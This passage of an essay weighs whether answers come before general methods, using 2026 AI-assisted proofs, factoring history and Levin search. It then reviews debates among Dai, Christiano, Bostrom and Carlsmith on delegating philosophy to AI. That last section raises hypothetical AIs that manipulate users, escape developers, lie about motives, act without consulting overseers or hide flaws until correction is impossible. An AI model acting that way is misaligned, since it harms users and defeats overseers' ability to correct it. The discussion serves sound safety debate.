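They also had a solved example in Stepanov's argument for curves over finite fields, from which the proof descends. That argument relies on a function that vanishes to a high order at every solution, and ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge identified a promising setting, and Claude found a way to imitate the effect there with a long chain of operations on automorphic forms, the subject where Deligne had found his missing idea.

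Alpöge's part in the proof makes it weaker evidence for a general solver than the headline suggests. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report in which the journalist Konstantin Kakaes contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. Torres also cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

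### Linear programming

Four days later, OpenAI released solutions to two problems in linear programming, which means making a total as large or small as possible while obeying limits on the quantities that go into it. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts calls them the two big open problems in optimisation.

Suppose a bakery earns £3 on each tray of bread and £2 on each tray of cakes. It can bake at most four trays, of which at most three can be bread. On a graph, the possible plans fill a four-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 4), where the first number is trays of bread and the second is trays of cakes. A best plan always lies at a corner, in this case (3, 1), which earns £11. The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, moves along the edges from corner to corner, improving the total as it goes. It can reach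 the best corner from (0, 0) in two steps.

With more products, the region has more dimensions and can have an enormous number of corners. Warren Hirsch asked whether you can always get from any corner to any other in at most n − d steps, where n is the number of sides and d is the number of dimensions. For the bakery, the limit is 4 − 2 = 2. For a cube, it is 6 − 3 = 3, which is the number of steps between opposite corners. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a shape that needs slightly more steps than Hirsch's limit.

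That left the *polynomial Hirsch conjecture*, which is that some formula such as n² or n³d always gives enough steps. If it were false, no version of the simplex method that only moves from corner to corner could be fast in every case. Huiberts recalls that experts disagreed about it and most would not have bet either way. OpenAI settled it on the same day as a separate conjecture about families of sets. Kalai (2026) writes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* that he had run an online collaboration to prove or disprove the first conjecture in 2010, and another on the second in 2015–16.

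The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false. OpenAI's proof describes shapes for which the number of steps eventually exceeds every polynomial formula. Huiberts points out that this holds even if each step can cross a face with many dimensions instead of following a single edge. But the smallest shape the proof constructs apparently has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions. Practical versions of the simplex method also often shift the limits slightly rather than only following edges, and Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that this kind of method can be fast.

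OpenAI's other result is an algorithm. Since Leonid Khachiyan's work in 1979, mathematicians have known how to solve every linear program reasonably fast, but the number of arithmetic steps could grow with the number of digits in the data. If the bakery measured its profits to the nearest hundredth of a penny, the calculation might take more steps, even with the same number of products and limits. The number of steps in the new algorithm depends only on the number of quantities and limits. The algorithm is both the answer to an open problem and a method for solving a very large class of problems, so a general solver found a more specialised method.

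### Beating the fast Fourier transform

On the same day, OpenAI also showed how much work it takes to compute a Fourier transform, which turns a list of measurements, such as a sound recording, into a list of how strongly each frequency is present. The *Walsh–Hadamard transform* is a close relative that uses only addition and subtraction. For four numbers a, b, c and d, it gives:

a + b + c + d, a − b + c − d, a + b − c − d, a − b − c + d

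Calculating each line separately takes 12 additions and subtractions. Calculating a + b, a − b, c + d and c − d first, then combining them, takes only eight. The last line, for example, is (a − b) − (c − d). For N numbers, the same method takes N log N operations, using logarithms to base 2, so 1,024 numbers need 10,240 operations instead of about a million. James Cooley and John Tukey published the corresponding fast Fourier transform in 1965.

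Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that earlier researchers had made only small savings on N log N. Others had proved that N log N was the minimum, but only by restricting the calculation, for example by banning multiplication by numbers larger than one. OpenAI's theorem has no such restriction and shows that the minimum is about N times the square root of log N, apart from factors that grow more slowly than any power of log N.

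A simplified example shows where a square root can come from. The transform repeatedly multiplies by +1 or −1. Suppose we multiply 100 such signs and k of them are −1. The product is +1 if k is even and −1 if k is odd. A polynomial in k that matches the product for every k from 0 to 100 must change sign 100 times, so its degree must be at least 100. But if the signs are random, k is between 40 and 60 about 96 per cent of the time. A polynomial of degree 20 can match the product for those 21 values, and we can deal with the exceptions separately. The range of likely values grows roughly as the square root of the number of signs.

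OpenAI's algorithm uses a more elaborate version of this idea. It processes many inputs together, shifting their signs so that a low-degree polynomial gives the right result in almost every position. The positions where the polynomial fails are known in advance, so the algorithm can correct the results there.

The proof that nobody can do much better measures how complicated a grid of numbers is by its *rank* (the number of independent rows) and by its number of non-zero entries. If a calculation had too few steps, we could write the transform's grid as the sum of a grid of low rank and a grid with few non-zero entries, which the proof shows is impossible. The framework that combines these measures came from another paper in OpenAI's release, which also used it to find a faster way to multiply matrices. So the AI's theory here covered more than one problem, like some of the theories that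 people had built.

Maier reports that a blogger rebuilt the Lean version in about four hours. As a test, the blogger changed the square root in the theorem to a cube root, and the comparison program correctly rejected it.

The new method has little practical use so far. For a million measurements, log N is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the method saves at most a factor of four or five, before counting any extra work it needs. *What AI math is like* (2026) says that most of the recent AI-discovered algorithms are "galactic", meaning they are faster only for problems far too large to arise in practice.

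### Searches that still rely on a human idea

AI has made progress on elliptic curves mostly by using an existing method on a larger scale. The curve y² = x³ − 2 passes through the point (3, 5). The tangent there meets the curve again at (1.29, 0.383), another point whose coordinates are fractions. Repeating this kind of construction produces every such point on the curve from one starting point, so the curve has *rank* 1. Other curves need more starting points, and nobody knows whether there is a limit to how many.

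The Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. In August 2026 Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31, and the record has since risen to 32. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, people have searched about 10¹⁹ curves and found three with rank at least 32.

All the new curves came from the technique Elkies used in 2006, which finds promising curves by slicing a particular surface. The amateur number theorist Samuel Li has since found several other suitable surfaces. Andrej Dujella, who studies high-rank curves, told Quanta that AI is "now a real participant in the search", but that two decades earlier a person had constructed the geometric object behind the records. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, had half expected some unpublished general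 method to produce a new record every week, but he sees no hint that anyone has such a method.

The method came before the new curves, but it was Elkies's. A checker can verify that a curve has rank at least 32, but it doesn't help much with the larger question of whether ranks have a limit, because no number of such curves can settle it.

Several of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000, were also still open in late November 2026. Grigori Perelman solved one by 2003, and AI systems helped solve two more in 2026, the Riemann hypothesis and a problem about the equations of fluid flow.

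### Answers that nobody understands yet

Lean can establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true without helping anyone see why. Torres reports that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to extract the ideas. Nobody can read 17 million lines of code and use the idea elsewhere, as mathematicians could with Erdős's short proof about coloured lines. They can still use the theorem, because Lean lets them cite a result without reading its proof.

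OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, from October 2026, describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to study and interpret its newest results. If solving a problem includes understanding why the answer is true, people have not finished solving many of the problems on OpenAI's list.

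### Did the method come first?

The order depends on which problems we put in the class:

| Class of problems | Answers before the AI systems | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical problems in general | More than two thousand years of theorems | Object-first |
| The Riemann hypothesis and its versions over finite fields | Hasse in the 1930s, Weil in the 1940s, Deligne in 1973 | Object-first |
| Problems that were still open at the start of 2026 | None | Method-first |

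The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because open problems have no accepted answers by definition, so any method that solves them must come before the answers. Calculus would also come before the answers if we counted only the areas that nobody had found before Newton. The makers of these systems wanted to solve mathematical problems in general, and in that broader class the answers came long before the method.

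In principle, the systems didn't need those answers, because a checker is enough. A computer could list every possible text in order of length and use Lean to check whether each one proves the Riemann hypothesis. If a proof exists, the computer would eventually find it. In practice this would take far too long, because with only 100 characters to choose from, there are 10⁴⁰ texts of 20 characters. A useful solver needs some sense of which steps are worth trying. Perhaps a system could learn this from Lean alone, as AlphaZero learned chess from the rules, but AlphaProof doesn't show whether that is possible, because it started with proofs that people had written.

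The case still supports Dai's view of where to put the effort. Mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years. The engineers who built Claude didn't have to solve it first, and their general system helped Alpöge finish the proof within months. Improving AI turned out to be a good use of time for someone who only wanted the answer, at least once there was a large body of mathematics for it to learn from.

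Yudkowsky's claim about what people understand first holds in another sense, because people have understood many theorems but still can't write down how a mathematician, or Claude, comes up with a proof. The engineers didn't need to know, because training produced a system that could find proofs without that knowledge. Neither Yudkowsky nor Dai discussed the possibility of such a system in their 2009 exchange, where finding a method meant understanding how it worked.

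## What decides which comes first

In nearly every case where people now have something close to a general method, someone had solved at least one problem of that kind before anyone found the method.

| Class of problems | First accepted answers | General method | What its makers built it from | Did it answer open problems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas under curves | About 250 BC | Newton, about 1665–1670 | The rule for powers and a link between areas and slopes | Yes |
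| Whether an integral has an elementary formula | 1833 | Risch, 1969–1970 | Liouville's theorem | Yes |
| Pappus's problem | Ancient, for three and four lines | Descartes, 1637 | Coordinates and algebra | Yes, for five lines or more |
| Sizes in the Weil conjectures | 1930s, for elliptic curves | Deligne, 1973 | Grothendieck's theory and an idea from another field | Yes |
| Checking mathematical proofs | Fifth century BC | Frege, 1879 | Proofs that mathematicians already accepted | Some |
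| Scientific discovery | Long before Bacon | None | – | – |
| Whether a treatment works | Before 1747 | Fisher, 1920s | Probability theory and crop experiments | Yes |
| Prices of gambles | About 1400 | Pascal, Fermat and Huygens, 1654–1657 | Reasoning about particular games | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem and similar choices | None agreed | Rival theories | Puzzles and ideas about causes | Disputed |
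| Research on people | 1975 | None, only principles | Cases and principles together | – |
| Which acts the law should punish | Ancient, often reversed | None agreed; Bentham's principle, 1780s | An idea about happiness | Disputed |
| Comparing populations | None that fit together | None | – | – |
| Strong chess play | Long before 1997 | AlphaZero, 2017 | The rules of chess | Yes |
| Protein shapes | 1958 | AlphaFold 2, 2020 | About 170,000 measured shapes | Yes |
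| Learning rules | Before 2013 | DiscoRL, 2025 | Games with scores | Yes |
| Proving theorems | Fifth century BC | AI systems, 2026 | Human writing and, for some, a proof checker | Yes |

The first answer in a class of problems will nearly always come before the method, even when the method is quite easy to find, because most classes contain some easy problems and a method has to handle the hard ones too. People can see that 15 is 3 × 5 long before they have a good way to factor a 100-digit number.

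Hard problems often can't be solved until someone finds a method. Descartes had his method before anyone could solve Pappus's problem for five lines, and Deligne needed Grothendieck's theory to prove the last of the Weil conjectures for higher-dimensional varieties. Yudkowsky's claim that people *start* to see through object-level problems before finding methods is therefore true of almost any class of problems, and so is Dai's claim that methods supply many of the later answers.

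The earlier answers also mattered far more in developing some methods, such as AlphaFold, than others, such as AlphaZero, a difference that the dates alone would not show.

### Is a method always at least as hard to find?

It seems we should expect people to find an answer before they find a method for getting it. Anyone who has the method can run it and get the answer, so finding the answer can't be harder than finding the method and running it.

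The argument's first step is right. If a method takes effort M to find and r to run, the easiest way of getting the answer takes at most M + r. But this is only an upper limit, and the easiest way may be to find the method and then run it. Getting onto a roof is no harder than building a ladder and climbing it, but someone with no other way up still has to build the ladder first.

Dai made a similar point in the comments on his post *on the purposes of decision theory research*. A commenter had suggested that any meta-level solution is trivially an object-level solution too. Dai agreed, but thought that working on the meta level could be the easier way to reach the object-level answer. He compared this to factoring a large number, where he thought looking for an algorithm would be much easier than tackling the number directly. He allowed an exception for object-level work that helps people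 understand the meta level.

### Factoring by hand and by sieve

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne included the 21-digit number 2⁶⁷ − 1 in a list that implied it was prime. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Checking this takes a few minutes with a pencil. According to a story by Eric Temple Bell, Cole did the multiplication on a blackboard without saying a word, and later said that finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays".

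Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, doubts the story, and Bell seems to be the only source for the three years. Cole's published note also shows that he used parts of a method to find this one answer by hand, rather than just trying one prime after another. He ruled out most candidates using existing tables and techniques from Adrien-Marie Legendre, who had worked a century earlier, and then tried the rest individually. Any prime that divides 2⁶⁷ − 1 must be one more than a multiple of 134, and that rule alone cuts the candidates up to the smaller factor from nearly 11 million primes to about 160,000.

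Later factoring methods grew out of an older trick, writing a number as the difference of two squares. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a school contest that gave him five minutes to factor 8051. He spent a couple of minutes looking for a clever way, switched to dividing by small primes, and ran out of time. The clever way is to notice that 8051 = 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

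Fermat had used this trick in the seventeenth century. *Historical Background of the Number Field Sieve Factoring Method* reproduces one of his examples, 2,027,651,281 = 44,021 × 46,061. If you start from the square root and try one whole number after another, you find the right pair of squares in only twelve attempts, because the two factors are so close together. For most numbers, the trick is too slow to be useful.

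In the 1920s Maurice Kraitchik saw that the difference between the squares doesn't have to equal the number. It can be a multiple of it. To factor 2041, he could compare it with nearby squares:

- 43² = 2041 − 192
- 45² = 2041 − 16
- 46² = 2041 + 75

None of the leftovers −192, −16 and 75 gives a difference of two squares directly, but their product is 230,400, which is 480². The product of 43, 45 and 46 is 89,010, so 89,010² − 480² is a multiple of 2041. That difference equals 88,530 × 89,490. Euclid's ancient procedure quickly finds that the largest number dividing both 88,530 and 2041 is 13, and 2041 = 13 × 157.

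Someone still had to spot which leftovers to multiply. John Brillhart and Michael Morrison turned this into routine algebra by recording whether each small prime divides a leftover an odd or an even number of times. In 1981 Pomerance created the *quadratic sieve* by adapting the ancient sieve for finding primes to quickly pick out leftovers with only small prime factors. In 1970 it was barely possible to factor "hard" numbers of 20 digits, but by 1990 the record was 116 digits.

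The best-known test of the quadratic sieve was RSA-129, a 129-digit number that the inventors of the RSA cipher published in *Scientific American* in August 1977. Anyone who could factor it could read a secret message and win $100. Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors, had estimated that factoring even a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, by Atkins, Graff and colleagues, describes how they factored RSA-129 with the help of about 600 volunteers, whose computers spent nearly 220 days collecting more than eight million useful relations between numbers. The first three combinations of these relations gave only 1 and the number itself. The fourth gave the two factors on 2 April 1994, and the decoded message became the paper's title.

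Atkins and colleagues suspect that Rivest miscounted a zero and should have said 4 quadrillion years, which would have been just as discouraging. They also calculated that his imaginary machine, which did a billion multiplications a second, would need about two months with a newer method based on elliptic curves. That is 240 quadrillion times faster than his original estimate, on the same machine.

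This supports Dai's analogy. For a number as large as RSA-129, working on methods was far better than trying to guess the factors. But factoring is unusually well suited to improving methods. Trying every possible divisor always works in principle, so people only needed a faster method. They could practise on numbers as small as 2041 and check their answers immediately by multiplying. As Pomerance points out, a method that produces a factor is useful even if nobody has proved that it works in general.

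Factoring also shows that Yudkowsky's argument from partial insight holds for the easier problems in a class, which may not include the most important one. He expected any progress on a method to appear first as progress on particular problems, and Kraitchik's trick did factor some numbers before anyone had turned it into a full method. But methods improved for years without revealing a single digit of the factors of RSA-129.

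The argument also holds only if whoever gains the insight can use it in their own thinking. The engineers who built the theorem-proving systems of 2026 greatly improved a method without necessarily getting better at proving theorems themselves.

### When a method pays for itself

Even when people could find a method, it may not be worth the trouble. Suppose it costs M to find and r each time someone uses it, and solving a problem by hand costs s. For n problems, the method costs M + rn in total and working by hand costs sn. As long as r is less than s, the method is cheaper when

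n > M / (s − r)

If M is 1,000 hours, s is 50 and r is 10, solving 25 problems takes 1,250 hours whether you work by hand or find a method first. Finding a method first is faster for a hundred problems but slower for ten. If a problem is practically impossible by hand, as RSA-129 was, s is so large that finding a method can save time even on a single problem.

This may explain some of the long delays. Ibn al-Haytham wanted the volume of one kind of solid, so he had little reason to work out sums of powers he didn't need. Fisher worked at an agricultural research station where new experiments kept coming, so a general way to design them was worth a lot of effort.

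In practice nobody knows M in advance, and the search for a method may fail. If the search has a 25 per cent chance of success, and failure means solving every problem by hand, the break-even point rises from 25 problems to 100. In general, the break-even point is M / [p(s − r)], where p is the chance of success.

Solving a few problems first can also make the method quicker to find. Suppose that solving ten by hand takes 500 hours but reveals enough to cut the time needed to find the method from 1,000 hours to 300. If the method then solves each of the other 15 problems in 10 hours, all 25 take 500 + 300 + 15 × 10 = 950 hours, which is less than either solving them all by hand or finding the method first. A sensible person who wanted the method from the start would still begin with particular problems, so the fact that people solved problems first doesn't show that aiming for a method was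 a mistake.

### Examples and checkers

If the makers of a method must rely on solved examples because they have no way to check new answers, somebody has to solve those problems first. AlphaFold, for example, depended on protein structures that laboratories had spent decades determining. A method that learns from examples can also pick up their mistakes, and it may fail on problems that don't resemble them.

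With a way to check answers, the search for a method doesn't have to wait for solved examples, because any answer that passes the check becomes one. AlphaProof used its checker this way when it practised on statements it had been given no proofs for. Getting a checker from solved examples is harder, since a thousand correct answers may not be enough to tell whether the next one is right.

People can sometimes prove that a method works without already knowing the answers it will give. For example, they can prove from the definition of multiplication that long multiplication always gives the right product, without knowing any large products in advance. But such a proof requires an exact definition of a right answer, which we lack for most questions in ethics.

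### Levin's universal search

How far can someone get with only a checker? In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a procedure that will eventually solve any problem that has a solution and a checker. For factoring, as *Universal Search* (2003) explains, it runs like this:

1. List all possible computer programs in order.
2. Give half of the computing time to the first program, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on.
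3. Whenever a program produces an answer, check it by multiplying.
4. Stop when an answer passes.

Most of these programs are nonsense, but the list includes the fastest possible factoring program. If it is fifth, it gets 1/32 of the time, so the whole search takes at most about 32 times as long as running that program alone. This multiple stays the same however large the number being factored is. Sheffield (2023), in *the best algorithm ever*, points out how strange it is that anyone can write down a procedure within a constant factor of the best one without knowing whether a fast way to factor numbers even exists.

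The constant is enormous. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) gives it as 2 to the power of the program's length in binary digits. Even a program of 100 digits, which is about twelve characters of text and much shorter than most useful programs, gives a factor of about 10³⁰. If that program took one second, the universal search could take about 4 × 10²² years.

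In 2002 Marcus Hutter published a version that multiplies the running time by only 5 and works for any well-defined problem, with or without a quick checker. It searches for proofs that a program is correct and fast. But it also adds a fixed delay that is again exponential in the length of the program and the proof.

Universal search may be the purest method-first case, because Levin got the idea from work on measuring information rather than from studying how people had solved search problems. He recalls being excited by the work of Andrey Kolmogorov, who had used a universal program (one that can run any other) to define how much information something contains. Levin noticed that a similar construction gave an optimal search.

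In practice the search fails for the same reason as a search through every possible proof. It gives sensible programs no priority over nonsense of the same length. Solved examples can guide the search by showing which kinds of steps have worked before, and so can a lot of practice against the checker.

### Hilbert's tenth problem

Some classes of problems have no general method, even though people can solve many of the individual problems. In the tenth problem on his 1900 list, the mathematician David Hilbert asked for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers.

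A short argument shows that x³ + y³ + z³ = 4 has no integer solutions. Every cube is within 1 of a multiple of 9, as 8, 27 and 64 are, so the sum of three cubes is within 3 of a multiple of 9, and 4 isn't. Solving x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 took a huge computer search, and nobody managed it until 2019, when Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found a solution with three 17-digit numbers.

In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, based on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that no procedure can decide every such equation. They showed how to turn any computer program into an equation that has a solution exactly when the program eventually stops. A procedure for deciding all these equations would therefore also let us predict whether any program stops, which Alan Turing had proved impossible in 1936. If we had a procedure for predicting this, we could write a program that applies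 it to its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted, so the prediction would be wrong.

Equations with no solution are the difficult ones. If an equation has a solution, a computer that tries all the whole numbers in turn will find it, and anyone can check it by substitution. If it has none, the computer will search forever, so somebody has to prove that no solution exists. Mathematicians have complete methods for some parts of the class, such as equations in which no unknown is squared or multiplied by another, but they can never cover all of it.

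The difficulty argument doesn't apply here, because there is no general method to compare with an answer. The break-even formula doesn't help either, since no amount of effort would produce one. A class like this will always need new ideas for particular problems, so there is no point in waiting for a general method. Moral particularists suspect that ethics is similar, but nobody has proved this.

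### How far to trust the cases

Eleven classes in the table have something close to a general method, and in all eleven the first answers came earlier. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the cases are famous ones and not a random sample. Cases tend to become famous when people struggle with particular problems for a long time before someone suddenly finds a general solution. Histories rarely include problems that someone invented and solved at about the same time.

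People also tend to define a class of problems after they have the method that solves it. Archimedes' contemporaries could not have listed every problem we now solve by integration, because areas, volumes and centres of gravity did not look like one subject until calculus. Once a class has a name, historians look back for early examples and usually find some. This makes cases where solutions came before the method look more common than they would if people had defined the classes in advance.

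Forgetting failed methods introduces a different bias. Around 1300 the Majorcan philosopher Ramon Llull designed rotating paper discs that combined basic concepts, which he hoped would settle religious disputes. In the seventeenth century Leibniz hoped people would one day end arguments by calculating. Most projects like these are obscure or forgotten, so a list of successful methods makes looking for one seem safer than it is. Many people also wasted years on single problems, such as squaring the circle, so a fair comparison should count both kinds of failure.

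Counting classes of problems also gives little weight to how many problems a method solves once people have it. Protein shapes count as one class in which people solved individual problems before finding a method, yet more than 99.9 per cent of the answers came from AlphaFold. Its predictions are less certain than laboratory measurements. Nobody records the date of each routine use of a method either, such as each new multiplication.

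A fairer test would start with a list that someone wrote before the outcomes were known, such as Hilbert's problems or the entries in an old encyclopedia of mathematics. Researchers could then:

1. pick entries at random and fix the boundaries of each class;
2. decide what would count as an answer and as a method;
3. ask historians who don't know the purpose of the study to date both;
4. keep the classes where people looked for a method and failed.

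Nobody seems to have published a study like this. It would be most informative about classes of problems where people had a good way to check answers from the beginning. If methods come late mainly because their makers need solved examples, the gap between answers and methods should be shorter in those classes. If the gap is just as long as in other classes, Yudkowsky's view that methods are much harder to find would look more likely.

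## Should philosophy be solved before it is handed to AI?

Whether solutions or methods usually come first, AI developers still have to decide which philosophical questions to answer themselves, which to leave to AI, and how long to wait.

### Dai's three designs

Dai's *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013) set out the options for building an AI powerful enough to take charge of the whole future. Such an AI would have to know what is valuable, which depends on moral philosophy and probably also on questions about consciousness and metaphysics. It would also need sound theories of decision and knowledge, or it might repeat the same mistakes forever.

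| Design | What the builders do | Dai's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | Solve the philosophical problems and write the answers into the AI | Philosophers make slow progress, and nobody can foresee every problem the AI will meet |
| Black-box | Have the AI use the minds of human philosophers, without knowing how philosophy works | It is hard to test or debug something you don't understand |
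| White-box | Work out how philosophy works and program it | Few people have tried, and there is little sign of progress |

Dai could foresee some of the problems for an AI with built-in answers. For example, someone might copy it, or it might discover that its basic picture of the world was wrong and have to work out what its goals meant in the corrected picture. He worried more about problems nobody had thought of.

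Dai also thought a black-box AI might need superhuman abilities before it could get answers from its philosophers. If so, nobody could test it safely beforehand, and it might do something disastrous in the meantime. One reader suggested filling the box with a simulated team of human researchers. The AI would protect them and wait for their conclusions, and its builders could test it on simpler boxes first. Dai replied that people would probably build cruder kinds of AI before they could simulate a brain accurately, so the plan would come too late.

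He thought the white-box design might be the most promising, but he wasn't optimistic about that either. He preferred to make people smarter first, for example through embryo selection. That would take ordinary science and engineering, which people are fairly good at, and they wouldn't have to get everything right on the first attempt.

Another commenter doubted that the white-box design was a separate option. Philosophers rejected the repugnant conclusion because it clashed with their values, not because it broke a rule of logic, and then looked for a consistent way to avoid it. A program that did philosophy like this would need those values from the start, even though people wanted the program partly to work out what their values are. Its builders would have to write the values in, as in the normative design, or get them from human minds, as in the black-box design.

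The commenter thought this was true even of sorting things into kinds, and cited a theorem by the physicist Satosi Watanabe. Two ducks and a swan can form eight groups, counting the empty one, and any two of the birds are together in exactly two of these, the pair and the whole set. If every group matters equally, the ducks have no more in common with each other than either has with the swan, so someone has to decide which properties matter.

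So a program for philosophy needs some values to start from, but they don't have to be the right ones. In reflective equilibrium, people start from judgments they may later reject, and a program could do the same if its builders could describe how people revise their judgments. That description is a large part of what Dai meant by metaphilosophy. The objection still makes it less likely that one program would lead people with different values to the same answers.

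### What an AI won't correct by itself

Yudkowsky distrusts anyone who offers a method while still confused about the problems. Builders can turn this into a practical test by asking whether they understand a problem well enough to check their program's answers. Suppose a team writes a program to do metaethics but has no idea what moral words mean, and the program concludes that moral facts are facts about what people would want after long reflection. The team can't tell whether the program has made a discovery or has a bug, as it could if it already understood the question.

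In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) gives another reason not to leave some questions open. He points out that an AI that keeps improving itself will fix many of its own faults. If it plays poker badly or doesn't understand general relativity, it will probably learn. But an AI that wants to make paperclips has no reason to stop wanting to, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die.

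Yudkowsky argued that an AI's decision theory and its starting probabilities are probably like this too. One example is the program that rewrites itself at 7 a.m. but still takes both boxes if the predictor examined it at 6:59.

Dai had used much the same point in 2009 to argue for the opposite policy. If an AI won't correct a bad decision theory, its builders have a reason to find the right one first, but also a reason not to install one that could be wrong. They can't leave out a decision theory altogether, because an AI that makes decisions must make them in some way, even if nobody chose it.

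Dai's solution is to start with whatever is most likely to correct itself. In the 2019 discussion where he compared philosophy to factoring, he guessed that correct metaphilosophy has a bigger "basin of attraction" than correct decision theory. Several flawed ways of doing philosophy might all lead to the right one, if people keep using them to criticise their own methods. Dai thought that people clearly don't have a decision theory that would correct itself like this, but that they plausibly have a way of doing philosophy that would.

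Philosophers sometimes correct their methods. In the twentieth century, many gave up logical positivism, which held that a claim is meaningless unless it is true by definition or can be tested, partly because that principle seemed to fail its own test. But philosophers have also disagreed for more than two thousand years, which is what we would expect if different starting points led to different conclusions.

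### Christiano's alternative

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks builders may not have to solve either decision theory or metaphilosophy. In a comment on Yudkowsky's article, he proposed an AI whose goal is to follow the conclusions people would reach on reflection. It would start with a temporary decision theory and replace it with whichever one they came to endorse. Builders already need a way to make an AI defer to people about values, and he thinks the same techniques would work for these questions.

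Christiano and Dai argued at length under *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* about whether anyone could test such an AI safely. Dai pointed out that a person who wants to know what an overseer would approve of can imagine being in the overseer's place. An AI with no philosophical ability of its own would have to build a model of the overseer's mind from scratch, which is a superhuman task.

Christiano answered with a thought experiment in which you work for a superintelligent alien whose values and philosophy are very different from yours. You could still serve it well by gathering resources, keeping it safe and in control of them, and avoiding anything it would find terrible. You wouldn't have to solve its philosophical problems, because it could solve them itself.

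Dai agreed that this would work while he was less intelligent than the alien. But if the alien came to trust him, it might make him more intelligent than itself. He might then decide that he understood its values well enough to act without consulting it, and be wrong in some subtle but disastrous way. The alien could have learned very little about this danger from his good behaviour before the upgrade.

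Christiano replied that the alien could upgrade him in small steps. Each version could look for flaws in the design and report them before a slightly more capable version could exploit them. A version that foresaw a possible catastrophe could also choose a cautious plan and explain why, and the alien would have good reason to reward it. Dai still expected some flaws to appear only at higher levels of ability, and thought time pressure was basically the only reason to take the risk.

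They also disagreed about how much oversight would slow the AI down. If an overseer insists on understanding every change, rivals with careless overseers could get ahead. Christiano proposed checking rarely. If explaining a decision takes 100 times as much work as making it, but the overseer asks for an explanation only once in 10,000 decisions, the average work per decision rises by 1 per cent.

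Dai objected that the AI would still have to predict what the overseer would say if asked, and would have to avoid anything the overseer was morally unsure about. For example, it might have to stop training other AIs with negative feedback in case this harms them.

With no time pressure, Christiano would not have started with AI. He thought people should do a great deal of philosophy unaided, perhaps for a very long time, then add one harmless computer aid and repeat the process. But he called this "quite an alien scenario", and he thought building the answers into the AI was the most dangerous of Dai's designs. The AI would have to work well in situations nobody had anticipated, and if its builders had made a mistake, the AI might hide it until they could no longer correct it.

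### Leaving philosophy to better thinkers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more general argument for postponing philosophy. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he writes that a superintelligence, or even people with moderately enhanced minds, "would outperform the current cast of thinkers" on fundamental questions.

*Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises the rest of Bostrom's case. A discovery gives people an answer earlier than they would otherwise have had it. If a philosopher spends a career on a question that better-equipped successors would have answered 30 years later, the benefit is having the answer for those 30 years. Having it early matters little for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, and Bostrom quotes a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of doing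 something important and didn't. He would work first on questions about AI safety, where having answers early could matter enormously.

The Riemann hypothesis is a good example for Bostrom's argument. A mathematician who put it aside in 2014 to work on AI safety would have waited only 12 years for the proof that Alpöge and Claude found in November 2026. But Lean could check that proof, and we have no similar way to check moral theories.

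One member of the reading group objected that the hardest questions in the book are philosophical, such as what we mean by "value". The reader thought a world dictator who wanted to reduce the risks would slow down all of science until philosophy caught up. Bostrom could accept that some philosophical questions are urgent, since he advises putting off only the ones that can wait.

In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions at about 60 per cent, and expects AIs to get closer to those answers than people do even if they can't. If so, insisting that people solve philosophy first could mean waiting for them to do work that AIs would do better.

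### Proposals from 2026

Joe Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026) that people needn't solve philosophy now, or even "meta-solve" it by becoming confident about which procedure would solve it. Carlsmith is a philosopher at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He thinks people have always had to take the next few steps without knowing the whole path. They constantly get philosophical questions wrong, from whether a hot dog is a sandwich to whether a remark was dishonest, and carry on anyway.

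Carlsmith worries about mistakes that could put people permanently on the wrong path. His main example is manipulation. A highly capable AI may know that its user will say yes to a choice explained one way and no to the same choice explained another way. The AI can't find out which explanation is fair just by asking the user, because the wording of that question may also determine the answer. He thinks systematic manipulation by AIs could be as bad as any other permanent catastrophe. Decisions about settling space or governing the world could also be hard to reverse.

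He suggests first building AIs that don't go rogue. People don't need sophisticated philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill everyone, escape from its developers or lie about its motives. Those AIs could then help researchers build others that handle subtler questions as people would on reflection. But he admits that researchers may not be able to postpone the question of manipulation, because the AIs that help with this research will already be able to manipulate them.

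Dai replied that AIs might overtake people in most fields while remaining worse at philosophy, and by then it could be too late to stop. He later noticed one narrow way out: the AIs might realise they were bad at philosophy and see why that was a reason to stop. He also asked whose philosophy they should learn. Builders could impose their own tradition on everyone, or have AIs reproduce the full range of human traditions, many of which must be wrong because they contradict one another.

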